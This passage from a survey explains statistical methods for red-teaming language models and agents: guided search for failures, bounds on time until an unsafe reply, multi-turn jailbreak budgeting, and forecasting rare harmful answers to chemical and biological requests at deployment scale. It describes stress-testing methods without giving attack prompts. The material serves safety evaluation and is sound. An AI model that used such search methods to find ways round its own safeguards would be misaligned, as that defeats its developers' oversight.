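| New questions based on likely failures | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
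| The same, with topics chosen for variety | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

The surrogate raised the failure rate on mathematics questions about fourfold, whether the questions were old or new. Its results on StrategyQA were less consistent. Choosing topics for variety reduced the failure rate to 26.0%, below the 30.3% for new questions without guidance, although another version of the surrogate reached 33.0%. Guidance helped more with four other models. For GPT-5, that other version of the surrogate, with varied topics, found failures on 18.9% of StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 5.1% without guidance.

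Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the answers used for marking, so its mistakes could distort the failure rates. The researchers checked its answers to 80 questions by hand and found eight wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of those, so the marking would have missed those failures. A safety team that uses one language model to grade another is likely to have the same problem, particularly if both come from the same developer.

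These experiments used mathematics questions, which have correct answers and which models get wrong fairly often. Unsafe behaviour is rarer and harder to grade, so the results are only indirect evidence about how to divide a red-team budget.

### One rule for information and harm

SEED-SET, from MIT and the defence company Saab, combines several aims in one selection rule, much as a compound design criterion does. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) use it to test autonomous systems, such as firefighting drones, in simulation. Each test is expensive, and people may disagree about which outcomes are worst.

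They use two linked surrogates. One predicts measurable outcomes from the scenario, such as the damage that a fire would cause. The other predicts how strongly a stakeholder would favour those outcomes, based on comparisons between pairs. The value of testing a scenario is

information about outcomes + information about preferences + expected preference score

In the firefighting test, each scenario had 30 settings, only nine of which mattered. GPT-4o stood in for the stakeholder, with instructions to favour scenarios with high chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading. The full rule found scenarios that matched these preferences better than those found by random sampling and three other methods. It also beat the preference score alone, which in turn beat the two information terms alone. So guiding the search by the stakeholder's idea of harm worked better than only seeking information,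 and adding a little exploration improved it further.

A high preference score does not always mean a failure, though. In a second test, on electricity grids, GPT-4o favoured plans that served neglected areas at low cost, so a high score meant a good plan. The experiments measure how efficiently SEED-SET finds the kind of scenario the user requests. SEED-SET also needs a complete list of measurable outcomes in advance, so it cannot target a harm that nobody thought to measure.

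### Long conversations and agent tasks

Some failures appear only after many attempts or late in a long conversation, so a team must decide how long to keep going with each prompt as well as which prompts to try. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many replies a language model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. They want to predict a number that this count will usually exceed.

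The simplest way to divide the budget is to draw a random stopping point for each prompt, regardless of what the prompt is. Suppose the budget allows an average of 100 replies per prompt, and the prediction for one prompt is that its first 1,000 replies will be safe. A random stopping point reaches 1,000 only about once in 23,000 draws, so the team almost never finds out whether the prediction is right. The better method chooses the stopping point based on the prompt.

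Feldman and Romano extended the work to multi-turn conversations in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) with DAPRO, which divides the budget dynamically. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent* (2026), Lotan, Feldman and Romano then adapted the approach to AI agents that receive a stream of tasks. They predict an upper limit on the number of steps an agent will need for each task. Their method, PROBE, either follows a task to its predicted limit or gives it no extra steps. With an average budget of 100 steps per task and a limit of 1,000, it could follow one task in ten to the limit.

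PROBE is more likely to follow a task when the result is predicted to be more useful, but the probability never falls below a fixed minimum. If it follows a task with a probability of 10% and the surrogate's prediction is wrong, the error counts ten times, to account for the nine similar tasks it did not follow. This weighting keeps the estimated error rate unbiased even if the surrogate's predictions are poor. The minimum cannot be too small, because a few heavily weighted errors would then make the estimate erratic.

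In experiments on software engineering, document search and instruction following, PROBE's limits held close to the intended 90% of the time. Uncorrected predictions held less often, and a simpler correction produced limits that were needlessly high. The researchers say the method could also predict how many steps an agent takes before it does something unsafe, but their experiments measured only successful completion.

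The guarantee applies to the average over all tasks, which is a serious weakness for the red team. Predictions that held for every task in the common area and for none in the severe area would still be right 90% of the time. A team would need a separate guarantee for each area, which Lotan and colleagues leave to future work.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A failure too rare to appear in 1,000 attempts may still be common among a billion conversations. Jones and colleagues forecast such failures by estimating each prompt's probability p of producing the unsafe behaviour, even if every reply so far has been safe. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the most dangerous prompts, extreme value theory suggests a straight-line relationship,

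log(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger values of n.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by a constant factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, for 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for 100,000.

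The researchers tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models they were built from. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

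Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to divide computing power between several language models that write red-team prompts, and report that this made the search more efficient. The forecasts can rank sources of prompts differently from the results so far. Suppose a second source has a worst probability of 10⁻³ in 100 prompts and 10⁻²·⁷ in 1,000. At 1,000 prompts it looks 20 times as dangerous as the first source. But its exponent shrinks by only a tenth with each tenfold increase in prompts, so its forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1 in 150, well below the first source's 1 in 60. A team with a large budget left should put more of it into the first source.

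The forecast rests on only ten prompts, so a different test set could give quite a different line. The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. It can forecast how often a known kind of request will succeed over a billion tries, but not what happens when users come up with a new kind.

### When search repeats itself

The main objection to guided search is that, because it learns from past failures, it may keep finding similar ones. It may then find the most failures but miss the worst ones, as Frankl and colleagues' targeted software tests did.

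One option is to build variety into the search. ProEval partly does this through its variance term, because testing a prompt reduces the surrogate's uncertainty about similar prompts and so directs the search elsewhere. But the existing questions it chose were still slightly less diverse than random ones. Choosing topics for variety raised the diversity of new StrategyQA-style questions from 0.71 to 0.74, but the failure rate fell by about a third.

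These diversity scores are also weak evidence that the failures differ in kind. ProEval varies the topics by having Gemini 3 Pro apply the pattern behind a likely failure to another subject. If a model makes the same arithmetic mistake about apples, trains and planets, the diversity score goes up, but the developer has only one thing to fix. Having people read the failures and group them by cause would be more useful to a safety team.

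The other reply is to reserve some attempts for random prompts, as PROBE's minimum probability does formally. The red team could make 300 random attempts in the severe area and 100 in the common area, and use the other 600 for guided search in both. If the random attempts in the severe area produced no failures, they would bound its failure rate at 1.0%. The guided attempts cannot tighten that bound in the usual way, because they are not a random sample of use.

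With this division, the standard error of the overall rate is 2.7 points, compared with 0.86 under Neyman allocation. That loss of precision seems acceptable, since a team that knows its model fails in roughly 9% of conversations needs to improve it whether the true figure is 7% or 11%. But if the severe area's failure rate is 0.1%, 300 random attempts have only a 26% chance of revealing a failure, so the team still depends on the guided search to find one.

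The random attempts also test the surrogate. If they reveal a kind of failure that 600 guided attempts missed, the team should move some of the search budget to random prompts until it refits the surrogate.
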